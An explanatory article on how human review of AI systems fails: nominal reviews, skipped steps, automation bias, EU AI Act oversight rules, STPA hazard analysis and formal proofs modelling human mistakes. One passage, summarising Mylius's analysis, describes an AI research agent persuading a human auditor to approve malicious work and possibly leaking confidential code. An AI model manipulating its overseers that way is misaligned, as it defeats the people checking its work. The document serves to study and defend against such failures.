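# Human review of AI systems when reviewers err or skip steps

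## Review procedures, safety goals and the ways reviewers fail

In human review of AI systems, a person checks what a system produces or proposes and can change or stop it. For example, a radiologist confirms or corrects a bleed that a program has marked on a head scan, and a software developer approves a command before a coding agent runs it. Organisations set up such checks because AI systems make mistakes that their makers cannot rule out in advance, and because the law requires them in some fields. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that oversight fails easily because people overlook wrong outputs, do not step in when they should, or introduce errors of their own.

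Human review can still provide protection when a reviewer fails, but how much depends on how the reviewer fails and what the rest of the procedure does about it. An *oversight procedure* is the prescribed sequence of steps by which people check an AI system's output or action before or after it takes effect. The *reviewer* is the person the procedure assigns to inspect an item and then approve, change or reject it. An *approval gate* is a point where the system must wait for a reviewer's decision before it acts. The *safety goal* is the condition the procedure exists to secure, stated so that someone can test it.

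### An example, and the five steps of a review

The following case is invented and will serve throughout. A company lets an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with software tools, tidy up its customer database. Whenever the agent asks to delete records from the live database, an approval gate holds the request. Two reviewers must each open the list of affected records, compare it with the work order (the written instruction on which records should go) and then approve. The company has two safety goals:

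- **Goal 1:** the agent deletes nothing unless two different people have inspected that exact list.
- **Goal 2:** there is at most one harmful deletion per 1,000 requests.

Reviews of this kind have five steps: selecting the item, presenting it, inspecting it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Selection determines what reaches a reviewer. If the agent can also delete records through a maintenance script that bypasses the gate, records may be lost even when both reviewers make no mistakes. Some procedures select by risk. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends automating low-risk actions, asking for explicit human confirmation of medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. Under such a rule, a dangerous deletion labeled low-risk would be carried out without human review.

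Presentation covers what the reviewer gets to see. A screen that shows "412 inactive accounts" gives the reviewer the agent's own description of the list, which is what the reviewer needs to check. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from outside AI, the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral. The detection system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

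In the example, inspection means opening the list and comparing it with the work order. The decision comes next and requires authority as well as judgement, because a reviewer who is afraid to hold up a release has no real choice. The words "that exact list" in Goal 1 matter when the agent carries out the decision. If it reruns its search after the second approval and the search now matches 50 more records, it will delete records that nobody inspected, even though both reviewers did their work properly.

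### Misjudgements, skipped steps and nominal reviews

In a *misjudgement*, the reviewer does compare the list with the work order but wrongly concludes that they agree. The reviewer might miss, for example, that the order covers only accounts closed before 2020, while the list also includes accounts closed during 2020.

A *skipped step* is a required check that the reviewer does not carry out, whether or not anyone records an approval. In April 2025, two men brought firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The stadium's AI scanner had flagged both for a manual search, but nobody checked them with a metal-detecting wand, according to press reports cited by Chiodo and colleagues. Early accounts blamed human error. Chiodo and colleagues offer the plausible conjecture that frequent false alerts and the pre-match crowd may have left the staff tired and complacent.

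A *nominal review* is an approval given without the inspection it is supposed to certify. The clearest legal case concerns SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores banks used to decide on loans. Because the banks relied so heavily on the scores, in 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring as a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation generally prohibits. People were involved in the loan decisions, but on Chiodo and colleagues' reading they could simply approve every applicant above a threshold and reject everyone below it.

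Skipped steps and nominal reviews overlap, since approving without inspection skips the inspection, but they need separate treatment. If the second reviewer never answers and the software deletes the records after a timeout, someone has skipped a step without giving a nominal approval. A reviewer may also open the list, scroll to the bottom and click "approve" without reading a line, and the log will show every step as complete. Software can keep the approval button locked until the reviewer opens the list, but it cannot easily distinguish reading from scrolling. It offers no protection against an honest misjudgement.

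Two tendencies contribute to these failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer may inspect the work but explain away a discrepancy because the agent is usually right, or may skip the inspection altogether. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests pile up, and a developer who confirms a coding agent's commands all day is likely to develop it. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a related process in which people come to rely on a system more than the evidence warrants after many satisfactory results, and severe failures are too rare to correct them. Their curve of this process is a schematic drawing rather than a measurement. They also point out that a reviewer may lack the time, evidence or authority to do more than a nominal review, in which case urging the reviewer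 to pay attention will achieve little.

### Error rates and dependence

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer approves. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that a reviewer rejects. Each has its own denominator:

miss rate = harmful items approved ÷ harmful items reviewed

false alarm rate = sound items rejected ÷ sound items reviewed

Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%, and the company will soon replace that reviewer or route work around the review. Daily operation also does not reveal the miss rate directly, because harmful items that slip through often go unnoticed. Experimenters therefore plant known faults, or *seeded errors*, among the real items and count how many the reviewers find.

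With two reviewers, *dependence* also matters, which is the degree to which one reviewer's failure makes another's failure on the same item more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 100 is harmful and that each reviewer misses 20% of the harmful ones. If their failures are independent, both miss the same harmful request in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, which gives 0.4 harmful deletions per 1,000 requests. If the second reviewer fails whenever the first does, the pair is no better than one person, which gives 2 per 1,000. Only the independent pair meets Goal 2, even though the individual miss rates are the same in both cases. Dependence can arise because the reviewers see the same misleading summary, had the same training, or know that a colleague has already approved.

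### Two senses in which a procedure can hold

A *trace* is one possible sequence of events in a run of the procedure. In one trace of the database example, the agent submits a list, Anna opens and approves it, Ben approves it without opening it, and the agent carries out the deletion. Goal 1 holds if no permitted trace violates it, so a single permitted trace like this one refutes it, however rarely it occurs. Goal 2 holds if violations stay below a stated rate, so neither a single harmful deletion nor a month without one is enough to settle whether it holds.

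Each goal can be met while the other fails. Two conscientious people may inspect every list, which meets Goal 1, yet misjudge so many that the company loses data every week. Or the agent may be so reliable that harmful requests hardly ever occur, which meets Goal 2 even if nobody reads anything. The good record then depends on the agent alone and would end with the first bad update to it.

What Goal 1 claims depends on which runs count as "permitted". If an analyst assumes that reviewers always follow the procedure, the goal holds almost by definition, because the procedure prescribes two inspections. The claim becomes informative once the analyst also includes runs in which a reviewer skips a step, approves twice under two accounts or opens an outdated list, and checks whether the gate blocks the deletion in all of them. A statement that a procedure "cannot fail" is therefore incomplete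 unless it lists the mistakes that the analysis included.

Goal 1 also has a weakness, because "inspected" refers partly to something in the reviewer's head. A log can show that Anna had version 7 of the list open for four minutes, but we can only infer whether she compared it with the work order. Goal 2 avoids this problem, but it needs a definition of "harmful" and counts the loss of ten records the same as the loss of ten million. Gaube and colleagues' measure would distinguish these losses because it includes severity as well as likelihood.

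### Grades of human involvement

How much a reviewer can affect the result is separate from how well the reviewer works. Chiodo and colleagues grade this influence with concepts from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. They start from the *oracle machine*, an algorithm that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. The algorithm does not determine how the oracle arrives at its answers. In their model, the AI system and its workflow are the machine, and the human is the oracle. They do not assume that the human is correct, consistent or even the same person each time.

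Because the answers can vary, the machine on its own defines a *computation tree*, with a fork wherever different answers lead to different continuations. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a *real query* if there is a fork at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. An emergency stop does not count as an output. This definition excludes questions that only look like consultation, such as a choice between paths that end in the same place. It yields three grades:

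- In *trivial monitoring* the machine makes no real queries, and the human can only let it proceed or halt it. The machine computes a *total function*, meaning that it has a fixed output for every input whatever the human thinks.
- In *endpoint action* the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. This corresponds to a *many-one reduction*, in which an algorithm converts a problem into a single question for the oracle and adopts the reply.
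- In *involved interaction* there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and later questions may depend on earlier answers. This corresponds to a *Turing reduction*, in which an algorithm may consult the oracle as often as it likes and compute in between.

Their example is a route planner, which may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a conversation that starts with "I want to visit my sibling" and may end with advice to take the train.

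On this scale, the approval gate in the database example is trivial monitoring, even with two people assigned to every request, because the reviewers can stop the deletion but cannot change what it covers. If the agent offered three versions of the list, choosing one would be an endpoint action. If it asked along the way whether "inactive" includes suspended customers, and then whether to keep accounts with open invoices, the interaction would count as involved.

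Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because more real queries give the human more influence. The queries also break one opaque computation into smaller stretches with an intelligible question between them, so a person may notice trouble early. Chiodo and colleagues concede that long exchanges tire people, that biases accumulate over many decision points, and that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement. It also becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result, so there is a tradeoff between explainability and clear responsibility. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment in which more queries lowered a miss rate. For the two database goals, the power to stop matters most, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call it a crucial safety role. A process with little involvement can still have a very good gate, provided that the reviewers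 really inspect.

The scale is most useful for describing how human review decays. A bank official who weighs a credit score against other information performs an endpoint action. If the official starts applying a fixed threshold, a program could do the same job, and the arrangement has slipped back to trivial monitoring with no change to the software or the organisation chart. This also makes the grade hard to certify. A human's presence is easy to show, but proving that the human contributes something requires proof that no simpler arrangement would give the same results.

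The abstract model also leaves out human limits. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, slightly over a million, but only the series is feasible for a person. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a five-category taxonomy of failures. The right-hand column below applies it to the invented database.

| Category | Failures that Chiodo and colleagues list | Database example |
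|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs | The agent's search also matches active customers |
| Process and workflow | Too little time, power or support; late notification | Reviewers have 30 seconds per request |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible outputs, poor training | The screen shows 50 of 4,000 records |
| Human component | Automation bias, fatigue, overload, lack of courage | Ben approves because Anna did |
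| Exogenous circumstances | Unreasonable laws or expectations, outside pressure | A client's deadline leaves no room for a rejection |

The categories come from ethics consultations that one of the researchers held with more than 25 AI startups between 2020 and 2022, along with workshops at three further companies. The team then compared the categories with published research. They help an investigator decide where to look for failures, but don't show how common each failure is.

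A fatal collision in March 2018 between a self-driving Uber test car and a pedestrian involved several categories of failure. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the driver to do. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time, so no driver could have relied on the warning. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and might have braked in time if watching the road. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver alone, and Chiodo and colleagues object that this shielded the company from responsibility for its technology and its poor safety culture.

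### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a class that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

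The overseers themselves must be in a position to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
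- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, and a reviewer can be fully aware of automation bias and still be swayed by it. It is therefore unsettled what would prove compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether the oversight works. A procedure full of nominal reviews would pass a checklist if the training records and the stop button were in order.

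The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match has significant consequences for the person concerned. The rule has the same form as Goal 1, since a single action on an unconfirmed match breaks it. Requiring separate checks rules out a joint signature, but the two people's errors may not be independent if both compare the same blurred image. If the two-person rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

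None of these requirements apply yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because they form part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

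## Hazard analysis: which reviewer mistakes can cause harm

An analyst can use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method from safety engineering, to list the mistakes that a review procedure should withstand. Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use STPA to work out how a system of people and machines can become dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

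In STPA, the analyst treats safety as a matter of control and looks for ways a person or program that should keep a process within safe limits could fail to do so. With older techniques, such as failure mode and effects analysis, engineers examine how each part of a system could break. Those techniques are of limited use for a review procedure, because records can be lost without anything breaking. In the database example, the agent, the screen and both reviewers could all work as intended, and the company could still lose customers' records because the list changed between approval and deletion.

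### From losses to causes in four steps

**Step 1: name the losses and hazards.** A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as the destruction of customer records that the company still needs. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The database company might write down two:

- **Hazard A:** the agent deletes records that the work order does not cover.
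- **Hazard B:** the agent deletes a list that two people have not inspected.

The wording of the hazard determines which mistakes the analysis can find. If the analyst lists only Hazard A, the analysis will not count a nominal review of a harmless list as unsafe. Under Hazard B, every nominal review is unsafe, whether or not the list was sound. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a hazard like Hazard B in its analysis of an AI coding agent inside a company. The hazard is that the company integrates the agent's output without effective independent verification.

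The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a *safety constraint*, for example that the agent must not delete a list unless two people have inspected it. Carlucci and colleagues add two fallback constraints to each hazard, one for what must happen if the hazard arises anyway and one for recovery after a loss. For the database, these could require the software to halt a deletion once an approval turns out to be missing, and to restore the lost records from a backup.

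In step 2, the analyst draws a diagram of *controllers*, which may be people, teams or programs, and the processes they control. Downward arrows show *control actions* (commands), and upward arrows show *feedback*. In the example, a data manager sets the rules for Anna and Ben, who approve or reject requests at the gate. The gate releases or blocks the agent's requests, and the agent changes the database. Each controller has a *process model*, which is its beliefs about the state of what it controls, and a *control algorithm*, which is how it chooses an action.

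The diagram shows two weaknesses that exist even if no one makes a mistake. Anna and Ben learn about the list partly from the agent's own summary. The diagram also shows no feedback to them about the database after a deletion, so they may never find out which harmful requests they approved.

**Step 3: list the unsafe control actions.** Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four ways in which a control action can cause a hazard:

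- the controller does not provide it;
- the controller provides it when it should not;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

An entry must include the context, since approving is right for one list and wrong for another. The fourth way applies only to actions that last. A click on "approve" has no duration, and Carlucci and colleagues leave the column for this way empty for all seven control actions in their table. But the permission the click creates does last, so it belongs in an analysis of the database.

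In **step 4**, the analyst traces how each unsafe action could come about. The resulting *loss scenarios* give the analyst causes to remove, and therefore more specific constraints. The table below applies the last two steps to the invented database.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Unsafe reviewer action | Possible cause | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Ben does not reject a harmful request, and the software deletes the records after a timeout | Ben is on leave and nobody has taken over his requests | The gate must treat silence as a rejection |
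| Wrongly provided | Ben approves a list that includes active customers | He sees Anna's approval and skips his own inspection | The gate must hide each decision until both reviewers have decided |
| Wrong time or order | Anna withdraws a mistaken approval after the deletion has begun | The agent starts within a second of the second approval | The agent must wait 30 minutes after the second approval |
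| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Anna leaves her approval in force for a week, while some customers reactivate their accounts | The gate stores approvals without an expiry date | An approval must lapse after an hour, or at once if the list or an account on it changes |

The second row needs more than one constraint. Hiding Anna's decision may stop Ben from copying it, but it will not help if he reads the list and misunderstands the work order. The analyst cannot distinguish an honest misjudgement from a nominal review until step 4, because in step 3 both appear as Ben approving a harmful list.

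Carlucci and colleagues use four questions to search for causes, and these also apply to Ben's decision. Could he have correct information and still decide wrongly? He might misread a closing date. Could his information be wrong, late or incomplete? The screen might show only 50 of 4,000 records. Could he decide correctly without his decision reaching the gate? The system might attach his rejection to another request. Could the gate receive his rejection and the records disappear anyway? The agent might delete them through a maintenance script. In the last two cases the company is harmed even though Ben decided correctly, so better reviewer training would not have prevented it.

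### Applying the method to AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) made an early attempt to find out how much of STPA applies to AI. They tested it on a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Step 3 needed hardly any change. In step 1 they had to broaden the definition of a loss, because the people involved also cared about privacy, patients' autonomy and creative diversity. In step 4 they added scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes a system's abilities and the safeguards do not keep up.

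Their change to step 2 matters most for human review. STPA diagrams usually give each part a fixed place as controller or controlled process, but Rismani and colleagues found that the roles can switch. A doctor who may ignore the sepsis alert controls the decision. If the hospital requires doctors to use the alert, the program constrains the doctor and becomes a controller in practice, even though its official role is to support decisions. The credit score constrained the bank officials who applied it as a fixed threshold in much the same way. An analyst who copies the official organisation chart will therefore draw a reviewer above the AI system even where the influence runs mostly the other way.

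Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it and might leak confidential code. This case comes from work on safeguards that should hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. In one unsafe control action, the software that routes the agent's work asks a human auditor to check a suspicious piece, and the auditor answers that this malicious work is trustworthy. Mylius traced this to a scenario in which the agent persuades the auditor. The causes were that the auditor is open to persuasion, the design gives the agent a channel for persuasive text, and the company neither rotates auditors nor has anyone check their decisions. In another scenario, staff notice a leak but delay the shutdown because the company wants its research finished and the staff lack the authority to insist.

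Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The case study makes this plausible but does not measure the advantage. Mylius compared the results with a published safety argument for the same scenario, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and did not have a second team analyse the system by ordinary brainstorming. Mylius's best figure on practical value comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot supports the method in general but does not show how well STPA finds reviewers' mistakes.

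*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines a prototype robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. The radiographer has to approve the robot's planned movement and later triggers the exposure. The team used two hazard analyses, including STPA for the interaction between people and the robot. Many of the hazards they found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than from broken parts. They responded with requirements that make safety depend less on a person acting at exactly the right moment. The 30-minute wait in the database table serves the same purpose by giving Anna time to correct a mistake she notices late.

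### Reviewers who are slower than the system

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect that when an AI system works much faster than its human overseers, it will be particularly hard to prevent the overseers from acting at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. Their example is an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. An overseer may take a faulty agent out of service too late, or put it back too soon because they wrongly believe it is now safe.

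Barrett and colleagues argue that when events move too fast for a person to react, the person has to act on predictions, and predictions about a complex AI system may be poor. In the database example, the manager could set a limit of 500 records per deletion in advance. No one would then have to react quickly, but the limit relies on a guess about which deletions will be harmful, and it would still allow the deletion of 50 important records.

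Carlucci and colleagues treat the difference in speed as a separate hazard, in which the system acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. To prevent this, detection and intervention must take less time than the system needs for any safety-relevant action. Otherwise, the company must slow the system down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. Where AI developers' published documents give a figure, Carlucci and colleagues put the delay between the end of an agent's session and human review at about 30 minutes. If the database company had no gate and reviewed deletions after the same delay, an agent that carried out one request every two minutes would complete 15 more before anyone looked at the first.

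A command to shut down an AI system can come too late even when the overseers have the power to give it. The decision may have to pass through a slow internal procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue or get lost among routine alerts. Automated software may also pass on the harmful output before the command arrives. Automation bias is another cause of late commands.

An approval gate removes part of this problem because the agent has to wait, but requests queue up when the agent submits them faster than reviewers can inspect them. In a hypothetical case where the agent submits 30 requests an hour and the reviewers can properly inspect 12, the backlog grows by 18 every hour. Unless the company slows the agent down or adds reviewers, the reviewers can only keep up by inspecting less, which meets the constraint on timing but gives up the one on independent verification.

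Neither team measured how often any of this happens. Barrett and colleagues analyzed one simple control loop. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical AI company from public documents, and they say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. The argument about speed is still convincing because it follows from comparing two durations, both of which a company can measure in its own logs.

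### Missing probabilities and missing arrows

STPA gives no probabilities. The database table lists four ways to lose records, but it doesn't show whether Ben copies Anna's decision once a year or ten times a day. An analyst can use the table to look for traces that violate Goal 1, but needs error probabilities from another source for Goal 2. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because estimates made without operating data would look more precise than they are. Mylius defends the qualitative approach, arguing that expert judgement may be the best guide to severe events with no precedent. That is a good reason to use STPA to find dangers, but it does not help a company decide which one to fix first.

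The method also works from a diagram of how review is supposed to operate, and practice can drift from it. Carlucci and colleagues examined such drift with another of the three techniques in their study, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. They used it to study how ordinary variations in the work of people and machines can combine into a danger without any single failure. One of their patterns begins when the number of code changes grows while the review rules and the number of reviewers stay the same. In another, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code and confirms the explanation instead of judging the code. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to happen even to careful reviewers with enough time.

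The completeness of the analysis also depends on the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They generated about 250 loss scenarios with a language model and checked them, but warn that this does not guarantee full coverage. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that does. The four categories help an analyst examine each action in the diagram thoroughly, but they cannot identify an action that is missing from it. Mutations, which are rules for generating mistakes mechanically from a written procedure, have the same limit.

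In the database example, an analyst who does not know about the maintenance script will not draw an arrow for it. Every entry in the table will then concern the gate, and the company could satisfy all four constraints while the agent deletes records by another route. The company can look for such gaps by comparing the diagram with the database's access log. Any deletion that did not come through the gate points to a missing arrow.

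## Formal proofs with human mistakes written into the procedure

A hazard analysis lists possible mistakes, but someone still has to work out the consequences of each one and can easily overlook a sequence of events. A program can do this work if the analyst writes the procedure as a mathematical model. It checks whether the safety goal holds in every sequence of events the model allows.

Such proofs help only if the model includes human mistakes, and many analyses leave them out. Wang and Pinto (2023) observe in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that safety analysis has traditionally treated the human operator only as a safeguard against other hazards, although operators fail too. Several research groups therefore add human mistakes to the model before attempting the proof.

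### Ceremonies, rules and traces

A *protocol* is a fixed exchange of messages between computers, such as the one a browser and a bank's server use to set up a secure connection. In 2007 the security researcher Carl Ellison introduced the term *security ceremony* for a protocol together with the people who take part in it. A ceremony includes what users see on a screen, what they say to one another and the objects they hand over. The database procedure is a ceremony with four participants: the agent, the gate, Anna and Ben.

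The *Tamarin prover* is a program that security researchers use to analyse protocols. In Tamarin, the state of a system is a collection of facts, and the same fact may occur more than once. Rules change the state. The rule for a simple version of the database gate could look like this:

Held(L), Approval(x, L), Approval(y, L) → Deleted(L)

Here L stands for any list, and x and y stand for any reviewers. The rule applies when the gate holds a request for L and two approvals of L are present. It uses up those three facts, produces Deleted(L), and adds the event Delete(L) to the trace. An analyst can also declare a fact *persistent*, so that rules can use it any number of times. If approvals were persistent, this gate could count a single click twice.

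The analyst writes the safety goal as a formula about the events in a trace. Tamarin assumes a violation, for example a deletion without two inspections, and works backwards through the rules that could have led to it. If every path ends in a contradiction, no permitted trace violates the goal, however many requests the agent submits. If a path leads back to a possible starting state, Tamarin shows the trace as a counterexample. Security researchers call this an "attack", even if it involves no attacker. The search may also never finish, because the number of possible runs is unlimited.

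### Mutations and matching mutations

Sempreboni and Viganò (2020), in *X-Men*, object that protocol analysts usually know only two kinds of participant, attackers and those who follow their instructions perfectly. A passenger who forgets to touch a card on a reader is neither. Their tool, also called X-Men, applies mutations to the human behaviour in a correct ceremony and passes each mutated model to Tamarin. Sempreboni and Viganò defined the first three of the following mutations, and Quamara and Viganò (2025), in *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, added the last:

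- **Skip:** the person leaves out one or more actions, such as sending or receiving a message.
- **Add:** the person sends an extra message or sends the same message twice. The original run continues alongside the mutated one.
- **Replace:** the person sends a different message from the one prescribed.
- **Disorder:** the person carries out actions in the wrong order.

Even someone who knows only their own name could in theory compose infinitely many messages from it. X-Men keeps the number finite by restricting people to things they already know. A replacement message must also have the same type or format as the original, so a passenger can present the wrong card but not a random string of digits.

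Adding only a human mistake to a model often makes the model get stuck. Suppose Ben never answers a request. The gate, as specified, waits for his approval, so the run stops. The analyst then learns nothing about the software the company actually built, which may behave differently. Programmers often add ways to handle users' mistakes after the specification is written, such as a timeout that releases the request after a day.

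X-Men therefore generates *matching mutations*, which change the other participants so they can continue after the mistake. In Ben's case, a matching mutation would stop the gate from waiting for his approval. The agent could then delete the list with Anna's approval alone, and Tamarin would report the violation.

However, the violation may exist only in the mutated gate. Someone must test the real gate or ask its developers whether it has such a timeout. If it doesn't, the reported violation is a false positive. Sempreboni and Viganò suggest turning the traces into test cases for the real software, but left this for future work.

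### The Oyster card

Sempreboni and Viganò tried the method on the Oyster card, which passengers use to pay for public transport in London. On the Underground, a passenger touches the card on a reader at the entrance, and the reader writes an identifier for that gate on the card. At the exit, the passenger touches the card again, and the gate calculates the fare from where the journey began. Sempreboni and Viganò based this description on their own journeys, not on documents from Transport for London, and included no attacker.

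They set three goals: the passenger touches in and out, uses the same card both times, and does not touch in and out with two cards at once. In slightly simplified notation, their formula for the first goal is:

for all passengers H, cards c and times j: Finish(H, c) @ j ⇒ there are a gate g and a time i with EntryRecorded(g, H) @ i and i < j

The sign "@" gives the time of an event, and "⇒" means "implies". The formula therefore requires an entrance gate to have recorded every passenger who finishes a journey.

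The skip mutation produced a passenger who does not touch in, perhaps because staff have left the gates open during rush hour. As specified, the exit gate requires an entry identifier on the card, but with the matching mutation it accepts a card without one, and the first goal fails. This matches what happens in London, where such a passenger could have to pay a maximum fare, between £8.00 and £19.80 at the time. With the replace mutation, the passenger touches in with one card and out with another, which the system treats as two incomplete journeys. Combining add and replace produced a passenger with two valid cards in their wallet, both of which the readers charge.

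Transport for London already used posters to warn passengers about incomplete journeys and double charges, so the results were not new, but they show that X-Men can derive realistic mistakes from a description of correct behaviour. The method also produces many variants to check, with 92 for the Oyster ceremony from the add mutation alone.

The results table lists no attack for a passenger who touches in but not out, even though this breaks the first goal as stated in words. The formula for that goal checks only for a record of entry, so a missing touch-out cannot violate it. Anyone who relies on a finding of "no attack" therefore has to compare the formula with the sentence it is supposed to express.

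A mutation can represent a programmer's shortcut as well as a user's mistake. In a second case, X-Men reproduced an old flaw in a Google service for signing in to several applications at once. The identity provider signed a statement of who the user was, but Google's version omitted some of the prescribed parts, so a dishonest application could reuse it to pose as the user elsewhere. Sempreboni and Viganò modelled the identity provider as a person who might sign only part of the statement, and Tamarin found the attack.

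### The reception kiosk

Quamara and Viganò applied the method to a planned AI-driven reception kiosk at the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. Visitors talk to an avatar that runs on a large language model. To get in, a visitor shows the kiosk a booking code that arrived by email. The kiosk emails back a verification link, and once the visitor has clicked it, sends an access code for the turnstiles. There are three goals:

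- **Kiosk goal A:** the visitor can obtain the access code only through the verification link.
- **Kiosk goal B:** the access code belongs to a valid booking.
- **Kiosk goal C:** the visitor cannot use two different booking codes to enter.

X-Men generated twelve mutated models. Quamara and Viganò's results table gives these outcomes:

| Mutation | Visitor's mistake | Goals broken |
|---|---|---|
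| Skip | Does not show the booking code | A, B |
| Skip | Does not click the link | A |
| Skip | Does not show the booking code, so receives no link | A |
| Skip | Overlooks the email with the link, so receives no access code | None |
| Skip | Does not receive the link | A |
| Skip | Does not receive the access code | None |
| Skip | Does not receive the link, so sends no verification data | None |
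| Skip | Does not receive the link, sends no data and receives no access code | A |
| Add | Shows two booking codes | C |
| Replace | Shows another booking code | A, B |
| Replace | Clicks the wrong link | A, B |
| Disorder | Scans the booking code again instead of clicking the link | A |

The visitor may click the wrong link in an email about a past or future booking, and the kiosk then issues an access code for that booking. If the visitor scans the booking code a second time, the kiosk accepts this out-of-order step as valid and sends another link. Two booking codes can start two parallel runs, in which the kiosk verifies the same visitor twice.

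The study's text contradicts this table in two places. Quamara and Viganò write that runs with skipped steps remain incomplete and do not violate the goals, yet the table marks violations in five of the eight skip models. They also write that Tamarin detects no attack when the visitor shows another booking code, because the wrong code is then used throughout the ceremony, yet the table marks goals A and B as broken in that case. The text may describe the kiosk as specified and the table the kiosk with matching mutations, but they do not say so.

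The outcomes for these six models are therefore unsettled until someone runs the models again. The text and the table do agree on the wrong link, the repeated scan and the two booking codes.

The formula for goal A also doesn't match its wording, much as in the Oyster case. The formula requires only that the kiosk issued a verification link before the visitor received the access code, not that the visitor clicked the link. A correct proof of the formula would therefore not establish the goal as worded.

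Quamara and Viganò recommend that the kiosk compare the current time with the booking time, in case a visitor shows the code for a different booking. They call this mix-up a vulnerability even where Tamarin reports no attack. This is sensible, since the kiosk could let in someone whose appointment is on another day.

### Vacuous truth

Their explanation for the skip models uses a rule of logic. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if A never happens, the statement is true whatever B is. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously true*. All three kiosk goals have this form. A visitor who forgets to bring a phone never receives an access code, so the goal "if the visitor receives an access code, then the kiosk has issued a link" cannot fail in that run.

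For an approval gate, this is often the desired result. If Ben never answers and the gate keeps holding the request, Goal 1 is vacuously true and the records are safe. But an analyst could mistake a fault in the model for a safe procedure. For example, a typing error in the gate's rule might make every deletion impossible. Tamarin would then prove Goal 1 for all four mutations, but the proof would not show whether the real gate is safe.

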